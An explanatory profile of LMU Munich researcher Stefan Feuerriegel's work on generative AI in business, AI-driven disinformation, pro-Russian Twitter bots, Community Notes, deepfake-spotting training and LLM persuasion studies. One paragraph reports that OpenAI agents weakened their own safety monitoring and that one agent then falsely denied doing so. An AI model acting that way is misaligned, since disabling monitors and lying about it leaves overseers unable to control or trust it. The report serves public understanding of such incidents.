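# Stefan Feuerriegel on generative AI, disinformation, persuasion and decision-making

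## His career and his account of generative AI in business and work

Stefan Feuerriegel is a professor at LMU Munich who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects business, online debate and the decisions of experts such as managers and doctors. He has headed the university's Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Management since August 2021. Before that he studied at RWTH Aachen, took his doctorate at the University of Freiburg in 2015 and worked as an assistant professor at ETH Zurich. His doctorate was in information systems research, a field between computer science and business administration that studies how organisations use computing. His current post belongs to both the LMU Munich School of Management and the Faculty of Mathematics, Informatics and Statistics. The institute explains on its home page, LMU Munich's *Double-Affiliation to Mathematics, Informatics and Statistics*,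 that it has this second affiliation because AI research relies on algorithms, programming and data analysis.

LMU Munich credits him with more than 70 journal articles and 80 conference papers. Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia and Amazon support his group, as do several public grants, and the university puts the funding at more than 5.5 million euros. Three companies came out of the research: TonalityTech, BLP Digital and ethonAI. The corporate support matters because he also comments on how businesses should use AI, which several of his supporters sell. His comments don't obviously favor their products, though, and he mostly tells managers to expect less from AI.

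Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in training data. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are generative AI models that produce text. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is content spread to deceive, including propaganda and fake news. For example, a government spreads disinformation when it plants a false story, and a reader who believes the story and passes it on is spreading misinformation.

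### The article *Generative AI*

His most general account of the technology is *Generative AI* (Feuerriegel, Hartmann and colleagues, 2023), an overview for researchers in information systems that contains no experiment. It came out in September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT. He wrote it with Jochen Hartmann of the Technical University of Munich, Christian Janiesch of TU Dortmund and Patrick Zschech of FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg.

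They start from a distinction in statistics. A discriminative model takes data X and learns the boundary that separates the data into classes Y, for example Y = 1 for a fraudulent payment and Y = 0 for an honest one. A generative model estimates the distribution that the data came from, either the joint distribution P(X, Y) or, when Y has very many dimensions, as a picture or a page of text does, P(Y) alone. It can then draw new samples from the estimated distribution, and those samples are the "generated" content. Commercial products mix the two approaches. ChatGPT's developers first trained a model to learn the distribution of language and then adjusted it with human feedback. People supplied example answers, users ranked competing outputs, and further training pushed the model towards outputs that would rank well.

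The article's main contribution is its division of generative AI into three levels: model, system and application. Feuerriegel and colleagues illustrate these with an example from programming. The model is Codex, a neural network that turns a description in words into program code but is of little use to most people on its own. The system is GitHub Copilot, which adds computing infrastructure, prompt processing and an interface for programmers. The application, the only level at which anybody solves a business problem, is software development inside an organisation, where developers use Copilot to write, review and document code.

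The division helps trace a strength or a fault to its source. Capable text generators existed before November 2022, and the authors attribute much of ChatGPT's spread to its ease of use, which is a property of the system. A model lacks information about recent events because its training data stop at some date. This fault starts in the model, but developers can fix much of it at the system level by connecting the model to a search function.

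The authors list four limitations:

- Wrong outputs. A model generates the most probable response to a prompt, which need not be the correct one. Plausible but false text of this kind goes by the name of hallucination. Asking the model for explanations or references helps users to check, but the model produces those by the same probabilistic process, so they can be wrong too.
- Bias. Models can amplify stereotypes in their training data, and the people who rank outputs during training can add biases of their own. OpenAI's image generator Dall-E 2 countered this at the system level by quietly rewriting prompts so that the pictures showed a more diverse range of people.
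- Copyright. A model may reproduce a protected work, or produce a derivative of one. It may even arrive at a logo close to that of Adidas without ever having seen the original.
- Energy. One estimate put the emissions from training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at 552 tonnes of CO2.

Feuerriegel and colleagues argue that these problems arise in the models themselves and will therefore probably last. The inference is loose, because developers replace models every few months and the article itself describes remedies at the other two levels. It is strongest for wrong outputs, because the method shared by these models produces probable answers, which are not always true.

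Other parts of the article have dated. It treats GPT-4 as the newest model behind ChatGPT, and gives BERT and GPT-3, with about 340 million and 175 billion parameters, as prominent examples of massive language models. Codex, its example of a model, is now the name of a system, because OpenAI has reused the name for a coding agent. More importantly, the article mostly pictures generative AI as an exchange in which a person writes a prompt, gets ideas from the output, and writes another prompt. It calls this co-creation, as opposed to delegation. People now delegate whole tasks to AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out many steps with other software before anyone looks at the result. Feuerriegel and his co-authors foresaw some of this. They write in a short passage that with "agentic" systems a human no longer has to make the first move, and that researchers should revisit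 the assumption that human agency comes first. That passage is relevant to his later comments on autonomy.

The article closes with a research agenda arranged by the departments of the journal, *Business & Information Systems Engineering*. Some questions are technical, such as how to adapt a model to medicine or finance without leaking proprietary data. Others are economic, including which jobs generative AI affects most, how it affects welfare, and whether it matters that a few large companies hold the data from users' conversations. The authors want causal evidence on such questions, for instance from field experiments that compare programmers with and without AI support. They also ask which countermeasures stop people from falling for AI-generated disinformation, a question Feuerriegel has spent much of his time on since.

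### Management, jobs and open source

He commented on AI in companies before ChatGPT existed. In LMU Munich's July 2022 interview *AI in management*, he offered a "one-second rule" that AI can take over whatever a person could do in one second. Software can read the total off an invoice and trigger the bank transfer, which saves a great deal of work for a company with a million customers. In a planned merger, it can measure how similar two firms are if someone can express the relevant attributes in numbers, but a manager must decide whether to buy the other firm. "AI can make predictions but not decisions," he said, so he did not believe that AI would soon be doing everyone's job.

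That sentence holds at least two claims. One is about ability. Feuerriegel said that AI normally lacks the data points for complex decisions, and that people who choose which data to supply are already deciding something, even if they don't notice. The other is about who ought to decide, and no improvement in the technology settles that. (There is also a technical reason why a good forecast does not tell anyone what to do, which his later research on causal machine learning takes up.)

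Parts of his claim about AI's ability are now out of date. He told the interviewer that AI needs human input wherever a task calls for creativity. Fourteen months later, he and his co-authors opened *Generative AI* by observing that recent advances had drastically changed the old belief that only humans could write poems, design fashion or compose songs. He also said that companies lagged partly because managers had no ready-made AI product they could open like Word or Excel. ChatGPT was released four months after the interview. The one-second rule fairly describes the invoice software of 2022, but not what AI agents can do today.

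He has been cautious about AI's effect on jobs, and so is the article on generative AI. It cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the technology could replace 300 million knowledge workers' jobs and raise world output by 7%, but it attributes the figures to industry reports and treats the effect on jobs as an open research question.

He asks more consistently for training. In 2022 he complained that many managers took AI for a Swiss army knife. He said they don't need to know the algorithms but do need some basic rules for using them. He later led a round table of researchers on AI in companies, which the Daimler and Benz Foundation's *Management decisions with artificial intelligence* summarises. The participants agreed that AI systems should be explainable, expected employees to need retraining, and planned a reference curriculum for AI training at work.

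Feuerriegel returned to the same concern in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in February 2024, discussing whether AI makes business administration redundant and, if not, how the subject should change. *Stefan Feuerriegel About How AI Changes the Area of Business Administration* (2024), a notice from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), where he is a principal investigator, gives the question but not his answer. The University of Mannheim's *Will artificial intelligence make business studies obsolete?* seems to describe the same article, but it presents the views of Mannheim professor Jannis Bischof. Bischof wants business graduates to be able to scrutinise an AI forecast and tell a robust market trend from a distortion. Feuerriegel's remarks of 2022 suggest a similar view, but Mannheim attributes this argument to Bischof.

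His comments on open source are more political. Shrestha, von Krogh and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Building Open-Source AI*, argue that companies increasingly restrict access to AI. Their example is OpenAI, which was founded to make research openly available but later closed off its findings. They accept that a firm may want a return on its investment, but they worry that closure concentrates power and could increase inequality in research, education and public use. They therefore want open-source AI, with open datasets, source code and models, to complement proprietary AI rather than replace it.

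Releasing code and models leaves two difficulties. A company can do both and still withhold a further ingredient named in *Generative AI*, the record of how millions of users talk to a chatbot and which answers they find helpful. Open models are also available to people who want to run the AI-assisted fake-news campaigns that Feuerriegel warned of in an interview a month later. The debate has since moved on to who will pay for the ecosystems that open models need. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) makes the case for broader public AI ecosystems, which would keep open-source AI accessible, trustworthy and able to compete with closed products. That goes further than the 2023 argument, which was about what developers should release.

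### The co-driver and the agents

*AI as co-driver* (2025), a profile in LMU Munich's research magazine, gives the fullest picture of how he talks to companies. It mixes his quotations with the writer's own claims, and a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

Feuerriegel says he spends a lot of time telling students and managers what AI cannot do. He calls this "dialing back the excessive expectations" and says successful work with AI can start once he has done it. He wants human decision-makers "in the driver's seat" in every phase, and he insists that managers continue to decide on mergers, takeovers and closures. He argues that because people make the decisions, they must be able to understand what the software suggests. To stop managers from thinking of AI as witchcraft, he likes to tell them that his group uses linear regression, which they learned in their second semester.

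The writer of the piece, rather than Feuerriegel, describes people who fear that AI is an actor and not a tool, and that it will soon dominate humanity. The writer asks whether there is any substance to this fear and answers "Not much, when you follow Stefan Feuerriegel" and his approach. The line that AI cannot administer justice, do politics or find somebody's true love is also the writer's. Neither Feuerriegel's quotations in the piece nor the 2022 interview contain his judgement on superintelligence, human extinction or loss of control, so he should not be counted as a sceptic about those risks or as someone who worries about them.

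The writer's verdict also depends on which machines the portrait covers. His examples are regressions that predict electricity prices from the weather, forecasts of when a company will have to replace a machine, and software that marks faulty semiconductors with heatmaps while human inspectors look at the same parts. The verdict is almost trivially right for tools like these, because a regression doesn't take initiative.

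AI agents, however, have improved quickly since. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced the test in "Remote Labor Index". Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3% for its newest model in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2".

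By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had also published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its own agents, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." (October 2026). ABC News's "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (October 2026) covered two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. These incidents are far from machines ruling over humanity, but the agents took steps that nobody had meant to authorise, so it is no longer right to say that concern about AI autonomy has little substance.

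Feuerriegel's idea that AI only supplies input to a human decision no longer describes a company whose agents carry out the work. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) rejects the view of such systems as neutral tools because groups of agents divide work into roles, fall into routines and produce results that no single agent's answer explains. But the same paper holds that a committee of agents does not create legitimacy by deliberating, and it keeps humans accountable. Feuerriegel's demand that people decide, and that they understand what they are approving, still holds. If anything, the incidents make it more urgent, and also harder to meet, since an agent may take hundreds of steps between human checks.

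His statements from 2026 are narrower and easier to test. In June his group and colleagues in Cologne and Paderborn launched LLM SoccerArena, which had language models predict football World Cup matches and scored the predictions against the results. LMU Munich's *FIFA World Cup* (2026) presents the project as a test of practical decision-making, as managers increasingly use language models to evaluate scenarios and prepare forecasts. Feuerriegel said that whether the models can reliably support real decisions is "critically important" for management research. Before the tournament GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 picked Spain, and Mistral Large picked France. In Paderborn University's *When ChatGPT predicts the World Cup* he said he cared less about which model was right than about what information each one looked for and whether it could distinguish a relevant signal from mere popularity.

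In 2022 he told managers where the limits of AI lay, whereas he is now measuring them. However, the benchmark tests football forecasts, and he had already separated forecasting from the rest of the job and conceded it to AI.

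## How false content spreads and how it can be countered

Two months after *Generative AI* came out, Feuerriegel took up its question about countermeasures to disinformation with six co-authors, including Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory and Nicolas Pröllochs of the University of Giessen. Their short comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *Research can help to tackle AI-generated disinformation* (2023), describes what they expect AI to change and what might help. It calls for research and reports no experiment, so most of its claims are predictions.

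### What AI changes about disinformation

Feuerriegel and his co-authors argue that AI-made disinformation may differ from human-made disinformation in scale, speed, ease of use and personalization. Propagandists can produce one false story in many versions and languages. They can make a fake picture in seconds, while manual editing took hours or days. They no longer need professional skills, which the authors say "may democratize the troll farm". They can also tailor messages to an audience's age, religion, politics or personality, even when they barely know its language and culture.

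Generative AI's scale, speed and ease of use make disinformation cheaper to produce, but only personalization would make a single message more convincing. Cheaper production matters most when production is what limits a campaign, and getting people's attention is often harder. Feuerriegel and his co-authors partly concede this in their comment, where they write that the effects of disinformation depend on its reach. In LMU's interview about the comment, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), Feuerriegel said he worried less about private individuals with ChatGPT, who rarely have much reach, than about states with a political agenda. He also said that human fact-checkers need up to 24 hours to verify a story, by which time it may have gone viral.

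The comment's central argument is that people and platforms should rely more on exogenous cues when they judge content. An exogenous cue lies outside the content: its source, a watermark, or who shares it. An endogenous cue is a sign of reliability in the content itself, such as correct grammar or consistent shadows. Endogenous cues lose their value because generative AI can produce clean prose and plausible lighting. Feuerriegel put it more bluntly in the interview. "As regards the content, there aren't any signs," he said, then corrected himself: "Or at least there soon won't be."

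Exogenous cues are not safe either. Feuerriegel pointed out that AI-generated websites can rank high in search engines, so a reader who looks for confirmation may find more of the same fabrication. The authors therefore ask researchers to find cues that are hard to game, and they admit a limit to almost every remedy they discuss:

- Platforms can add badges for verified users or labels for AI-generated content. Someone must decide whom to verify, labels will sometimes land on genuine content, and people who want to deceive won't label their own work.
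- Platforms can show how many people shared a text or how long they spent reading it, but propagandists can fake engagement.
- Users can write fact-checks for each other. This takes effort, and they may not make it.
- Teachers can train people to compare sources or to recognise typical AI errors. The authors did not know whether such training would sharpen judgement or only make people doubt everything, or whether the errors would persist in newer models.
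- Developers can embed watermarks, hidden signals that tell a platform that AI made the content. They would have to agree on a standard across many tools and platforms, and Feuerriegel expected some actors to build their own AI without watermarks.
- Detection software produces false alarms and will probably fall behind the generators.
- Governments can restrict deceptive uses of AI or the size of models. Malicious actors may ignore the rules, and existing models may already be good enough for them.
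- AI can write corrections at scale, but the authors wanted more evidence on their effects and ethics. (Feuerriegel has since studied AI-written counterspeech himself.)

Experts have not agreed on a best remedy since the comment was published. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, asked 54 experts to rate five remedies on a scale from 1 to 7. Regulation scored 5.24, watermarking 5.20, media literacy 5.07, enforcement by platforms 4.91 and technical detection 4.57. When the experts ranked the five, the average ranks were between 2.98 and 3.28, close to the 3 that every remedy would average if there were no agreement at all. Only about 12% of the people invited took part, and a poll of experts can't establish which remedies work. The results do suggest that the comment's long list of partial remedies reflected more than indecision.

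### Pro-Russian messages on Twitter

Feuerriegel told the interviewer that states would use these tools, and gave the propaganda around Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example. He had studied that propaganda with Pröllochs, Dominique Geissler and Dominik Bär, using data from before ChatGPT. *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine* (Geissler, Bär and colleagues, 2022) analysed 349,455 Twitter messages from February to July 2022.

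The team began with the hashtag #istandwithrussia, read a random sample of 1,000 messages that used it, and found three more: #standwithrussia, #istandwithputin and #standwithputin. A search for all four returned 368,762 messages. Some came from opponents of the war or from journalists, so the team removed messages that also used any of 19 anti-Russian hashtags, as well as posts by 44 Western news outlets and retweets of those posts. This removed about 5% of the messages. Human annotators then checked a sample of 100 messages. Where they saw a clear stance, their labels agreed well with the filter (a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was only fair (0.36) when neutral or unclear messages were included.

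About 251,000 of the 349,455 messages were retweets. The abstract says that the messages "received" these retweets, so a reader could mistakenly add the two figures. The estimate of 14.4 million users reached counts everyone who followed at least one of the accounts that posted the messages. This is a potential audience, since many followers will never have seen the posts, and other people may have seen the hashtags in Twitter's list of trending topics.

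To find bots, accounts run by software, the team used Botometer, a classifier that scores an account from 0 to 1 based on features such as its network and language. They counted accounts scoring above 0.5 as bots. Botometer returned scores for 82,604 of the 132,131 users (62.5%), and 20.28% of those counted as bots. It could not score the rest because of Twitter's content moderation, so the missing accounts are unlikely to be a random sample. The share of bots among all users could range from about 13%, if none of the missing accounts were bots, to about 50%, if all of them were.

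A worse problem is that Botometer and a second classifier hardly agree on which accounts are suspicious. The team compared Botometer with Bot Sentinel, which looks for trolls and coordinated accounts as well as bots, on 2,661 accounts. The two flagged similar shares, 25.29% and 26.53%, and the team took this as support for their estimate. But the classifiers agreed on only 61.93% of the individual accounts, and two classifiers that flagged accounts at random at those rates would agree on 61.6%. The similar totals are therefore weak support for the estimate.

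Geissler and colleagues report "robust support for a Russian propaganda campaign". Two thirds of the messages appeared from 2 to 4 March, starting on the day the United Nations General Assembly voted to deplore the invasion. Many of the suspected bots were created around the start of the invasion. The suspected bots produced a disproportionate 25.72% of retweets and boosted one another early on. They made up 20.3% of accounts in countries that abstained from the vote, compared with 16.6% in countries that voted for the resolution.

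This evidence fits a campaign, but it also fits other explanations. News of a UN vote prompts ordinary people to post too. The team chose its hashtags partly because journalists already suspected a campaign behind them, so the sample can't show how common such campaigns are. The share of bots also did not consistently match how countries voted. It was 24.2% in India, which abstained, and 23.9% in the United States, which did not, but only 10.2% in South Africa, which also abstained. Among *pro-Ukrainian* accounts in India the share was even higher, at 28.57%, which may reflect Indian Twitter or Botometer more than Russian targeting. Most importantly, a bot score does not show who runs the bot, since an intelligence service, a hired marketing firm and an enthusiast with a script could all leave the same traces.

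The team also collected 9.8 million pro-Ukrainian messages, about 28 times as many as the pro-Russian ones. Botometer classified 14.25% of the accounts behind them as bots, so much of the 20.28% on the pro-Russian side may reflect the platform's usual share of bots or the classifier's errors. Humans seldom retweeted the suspected bots, and the team accepts that the messages may not have swayed public opinion. The study documents a burst of pro-Russian activity in which automated accounts probably took part, but it doesn't establish that the Russian state organised it.

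In *Analyzing the Strategy of Propaganda using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Geissler and Feuerriegel then asked what the spreaders were trying to do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer defines a reward and the software learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and estimates the rewards that would explain it, much as one might infer a diner's tastes from their restaurant orders.

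At each step, the model places an account in one of four situations: someone has retweeted it, someone has replied in support, someone has replied in opposition, or nobody has reacted. The account then posts something new, retweets, replies or does nothing. That makes 16 combinations of situation and action. The model gives each a reward R = θᵀf, where f is a list of zeros and ones that identifies the combination and θ contains the weights to be estimated. A high reward means the account tends to take that action in that situation. The researchers fitted a separate model to every account and compared the averages for bots and humans.

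Bots and humans were both most active after someone had retweeted them. Bots posted and retweeted in every situation and responded more to support, whereas humans responded more to opposition. Geissler and Feuerriegel interpret this as a network of bots that support each other, alongside humans who argue with critics.

The sample behind this contrast is small. The method needs accounts with at least five messages and five reactions, which left 1,054 English-speaking users. Only 642 of those had a bot score, and about 71 of them counted as bots. The researchers also counted neutral replies as "opposing", so some humans who seem to argue with critics may have been answering a question. The estimated reward summarizes habitual behavior, and calling it a strategy assumes that someone planned that behavior.

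### Rumours and the wisdom of crowds

Ordinary users might stop false stories that bots and propagandists push. In *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022) tested this possibility on 126,301 Twitter cascades, the chains of retweets that grow from a single post, with 3.7 million retweets in total. They use "rumour" for any claim that spreads unconfirmed, whether it turns out true or false. They related the number and speed of retweets to a rumour's age and to its depth, meaning how many generations of users had already passed it on. Their regressions also accounted for differences between users, such as follower counts.

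All rumours attract fewer retweets as they get older, and false ones fade faster. Retweets also decline as a rumour is passed from user to user, but this decline is steeper for true rumours. If users were pooling their knowledge to weed out errors, it should be steeper for false rumours, because more people would have examined them. The authors conclude that users follow the herd, and that platforms can't wait for users to correct themselves.

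The pattern is good evidence against automatic correction and somewhat weaker evidence for herding. A false rumour that passes through ten generations of retweets may have reached a community that already believes it, whose members would share it without imitating anyone. Retweet counts don't show which explanation is right, but platforms need to act in either case.

### Community Notes

The 2023 comment nevertheless includes crowdsourced fact-checking among its remedies. This is consistent with the rumour study, because people can retweet with one click and no thought, whereas fact-checking requires them to make a judgement. The main example is Community Notes on X, which launched globally in December 2022 according to *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026). Registered contributors attach short notes to posts, other contributors rate the notes, and X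 displays those that people with differing views find helpful.

Pröllochs researched Community Notes alone and with colleagues such as Yuwei Chuai, Moritz Pilarski, Chiara Drolsbach and Kirill Solovev. MCML's *Research Group Stefan Feuerriegel* lists papers that Feuerriegel and Pröllochs wrote together on rumours, propaganda, hate speech and election advertising, but no study of Community Notes.

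The most important of these studies, by Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), examined the spread of misleading posts using a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group after an event with the change in a comparison group over the same time. The latest figures, in the University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*, cover 431 million reposts of 237,180 fact-checked posts. A fact-checking note reduced the later spread of a misleading post by 61.2% on average and made its author 94.3% more likely to delete it. A separate American team found a smaller effect on deletion, 32%, according to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers*.

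Notes often arrive after a post's most viral phase, which limits how many reposts they can prevent. If a post collects 80% of its reposts before the note appears, cutting the remaining 20% by 61.2% prevents only about 12% of the total. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) reports that only around 11.5% of notes are published and that the most active 10% of contributors write about 58% of notes.

Other recent work supports the comment's warning about effort. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) reports that raters avoid hard cases, so plausible misinformation, which most needs a note, is the most likely to go without one. In a simulation described in *Two Fault Lines* (2026), small coordinated groups could influence which notes appear. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that contributors often rely on professional fact-checks, so the system depends on the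 people whose workload it was meant to reduce.

Timely notes seem to limit the damage of individual misleading posts, but there is little sign that they reform the people who write such posts. One 2026 paper gives its result in its title, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*. Chuai, Sergeeva and colleagues, including Pröllochs, found in 2025 that notes provoke moral outrage in the replies to corrected posts.

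X is now trying to fix the delay with AI. In February 2026 it introduced Collaborative Notes, in which AI helps write the fact-checks. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines whether these notes could earn helpful ratings more often. Faster drafting would reduce one source of delay, but people would still have to rate the notes, and raters avoid the hard cases.

### Training people to spot deepfakes

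Feuerriegel's most direct test of a remedy is an experiment with Geissler and Claire Robertson on training people to recognize deepfakes, here meaning AI-generated images that look authentic. They recruited 1,200 people in the United States, of whom 1,112 remained after quality checks. They presented the work, *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025), at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction.

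The researchers assigned each person at random to one of five short trainings or to none:

- The textual training described five kinds of error: impossible anatomy, a look that is too perfect, objects that could not work, violations of physics, and culturally implausible scenes.
- The visual training added an example picture to each description.
- The gamified training had people click on the errors against a clock to win points.
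- The feedback training let people guess whether ten images were real and told them if they were right, without explaining any errors.
- The knowledge training explained in a paragraph how image generators work.

Everyone then judged ten deepfakes and five real photographs, and did so again with new images two weeks later. The team repeated the whole experiment with 600 new participants, following a plan it had registered in advance. The table shows the percentage of deepfakes each group recognised. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group without training.

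| Training | Main study, at once | Main study, two weeks later | Repeat study, at once | Repeat study, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 63.5 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| Textual | 68.8* | 68.1 | 79.8* | 75.8 |
| Visual | 74.3* | 68.4 | 81.1* | 77.5* |
| Gamified | 65.7 | 61.5 | 77.7* | 75.1 |
| Feedback | 60.0 | 63.6 | 69.2 | 74.9 |
| Knowledge | 64.5 | 64.0 | 71.8 | 69.3 |

The visual training had the largest immediate effect, a gain of 13 percentage points, followed by the textual training with 7.5. Both effects appeared again in the repeat study. Two weeks later, no training had a significant effect in the main study, and only the visual training did in the repeat. This suggests that a single short lesson helps, but much of the benefit may wear off within two weeks.

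The authors also conclude that the training did not make people more suspicious of real photographs, but their evidence for this is thin. They tested whether each trained group stayed within five points of the untrained one, and in the main study every test was inconclusive, so a larger drop remains possible. After the visual training, people recognised 80.0% of real photographs, compared with 84.0% without training. On those averages, the training improves overall accuracy only where roughly a quarter or more of the images are fake, and most people's feeds probably contain fewer fakes than that. In the repeat study, people recognised almost the same share of real photographs with the visual training (83.1%) as without training (83.3%), but the gamified group recognised only 74.8%, a significant drop.

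A deeper problem with the approach is that merged fingers and wrong reflections are endogenous cues, the kind that Feuerriegel and his co-authors had expected AI to make useless. The researchers made most of their teaching examples with DALL-E 3, an image generator from 2023, and admit that these pictures were not fully photorealistic.

Geissler and colleagues give four reasons why the training will stay relevant. One is that it teaches general skills of visual analysis that don't depend on any one generator. Their own results count against this, because the two trainings that named no specific errors (feedback and knowledge) produced no reliable gain, so people seem to have learned a list of flaws instead. They also hope that regulation will keep the best generators from people who would misuse them, although the 2023 comment expressed doubt that such rules would hold. They say the skills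 may carry over to audio and video, but elsewhere in the paper they warn that lessons about images may not transfer and could give people false confidence.

The best argument for training people to spot fakes is that many propagandists don't try to make them perfect. A crude fake is enough for an audience that scrolls quickly, and a trained viewer can still catch it. But cheap generators are improving too, and Feuerriegel noted in 2023 that images on social networks are often too small for anyone to see the mistakes.

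The training therefore looks like a stopgap whose list of errors needs regular updating, as the authors propose. The alternative that follows from the comment is to teach people to check where a picture came from, for example with a reverse image search. The authors pass over this because it takes time and people must repeat it for every suspicious image. That is a fair objection, but a search still works after AI learns to draw hands correctly. An experiment comparing the two kinds of training on images from current generators would show how well the more convenient method, looking for flaws, still works.

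## How persuasive AI-written content is

Training people to spot fakes matters most if the fakes would otherwise change their minds. Feuerriegel has used two experiments and a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies, to examine how persuasive AI-written content is.

### The meta-analysis

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (*Scientific Reports*, December 2025), Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel asked whether LLMs are more persuasive than humans. They searched five databases for English-language papers published after December 2022, ending the search on 22 May 2025.

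The search returned 199 records, 112 of them unique. The team excluded 63 based on their titles and abstracts and read the other 49 in full. Of these, 38 had an unsuitable design, for example because they did not properly compare AI messages with human ones. Four more lacked the necessary statistics, and their authors did not supply enough when asked. That left seven studies with 17,422 participants. Five of the studies contributed two effect sizes each and the other two contributed one each, for a total of 12.

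The studies measured persuasion on different scales, so the team converted each result into Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ is the average among people whom an LLM tried to persuade, M₂ is the average among people whom a human tried to persuade, and s is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. A positive g means the LLM did better.

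The pooled result was g = 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.048 to 0.093. If scores follow a bell curve, about 51% of people in the AI group score above the human group's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference. LLMs can persuade people even when g is near zero, because g measures only the difference between LLMs and humans. If an LLM and a human each shift opinions by five points, g is zero.

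The results also varied considerably between studies. An estimated 75.97% of this variation (I²) came from real differences between the studies rather than chance differences in who took part. A rough calculation from the sample sizes suggests that the true g in a new setting could lie between about -0.2 and 0.25. So although AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average, that average is a poor predictor of how they would compare in a particular campaign.

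### Why the results differ

Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement by format (a live chat or a single "one-shot" message), topic and model family. None of the three made a significant difference when they tested it alone. They then put all three into one model:

g = 0.442 − 0.494 (one-shot) − 0.221 (politics) − 0.271 (other topic) + 0.219 (GPT-3 family) − 0.236 (Claude 3 family)

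Each bracket equals 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The model predicts a baseline of 0.442 for an interactive chat about health with a GPT-4 model, which is a sizeable advantage for AI. Switching to a one-shot message gives 0.442 − 0.494 = −0.052, which is practically a tie. Keeping the chat but switching to politics gives 0.442 − 0.221 = 0.221.

The model seems to account for most of the disagreement. It explains 81.93% of the variance between studies and reduces I² to 35.51%. But none of the included studies tested an interactive chat about health, as all four health results come from one-shot messages, so the baseline is an extrapolation.

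The authors warn that five coefficients are a lot for 12 estimates and that the model may overfit, or fit quirks of these particular studies. The problem is worse than that because each study used only one combination of format, topic and model family, and the 12 estimates cover just seven distinct combinations. The model fits six numbers to them, counting the baseline. It would probably fit well even if format, topic and model family were unrelated to persuasion.

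Some of its predictions look wrong. For a Claude model chatting about something other than health or politics, it gives 0.442 − 0.271 − 0.236 = −0.065, a slight advantage for humans. The only included study of that kind found the opposite. In the updated version of that study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz-takers chatted with a partner who pushed them towards a right or a wrong answer. The quiz-takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, 59.9% of the time.

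In the model, the GPT-3 family is also more persuasive than its successor, GPT-4, and the penalty for one-shot messages is about ten times as large as in the test of format alone (-0.494 against -0.048). The model's coefficients are better treated as hypotheses to test in experiments than as findings.

### What later trials changed

The included studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Much larger trials have since tested newer ones, and they mostly favour AI.

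In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 LLMs. A chat with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

This is far better evidence for the power of conversation than the combined model, because the researchers varied the format and kept the LLM the same. It doesn't confirm the coefficient of -0.494, because that number describes AI's advantage over humans, who may also persuade better in conversation. Results also differ between experiments. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that interaction or targeting improved much on a single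 generic message.

The *Science* study also tested personalization, a concern raised in the 2023 comment. Giving the LLM information about the person it was talking to increased its persuasive effect by only 0.43 percentage points on average. Instructing it to argue with facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist may not need the best model on the market. But the methods that made the LLMs more persuasive also made them less accurate.

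The comparison also depends on which humans AI is measured against, since "human persuaders" can mean anyone from a survey participant to a professional. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Relative to a chat about a neutral topic, ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points; professional canvassers by 6.9; winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2; elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3; and AI by about 13. None of the 275 people who competed in the paper's first two studies was reliably better than AI.

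The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They reached 9.7 points, not significantly more than before. The AI tied with the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent after about 90 seconds. These limits reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. AI's advantage in these trials seems to come largely from how much it can say. This is a worrying result for disinformation, because accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large shifts in opinion, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

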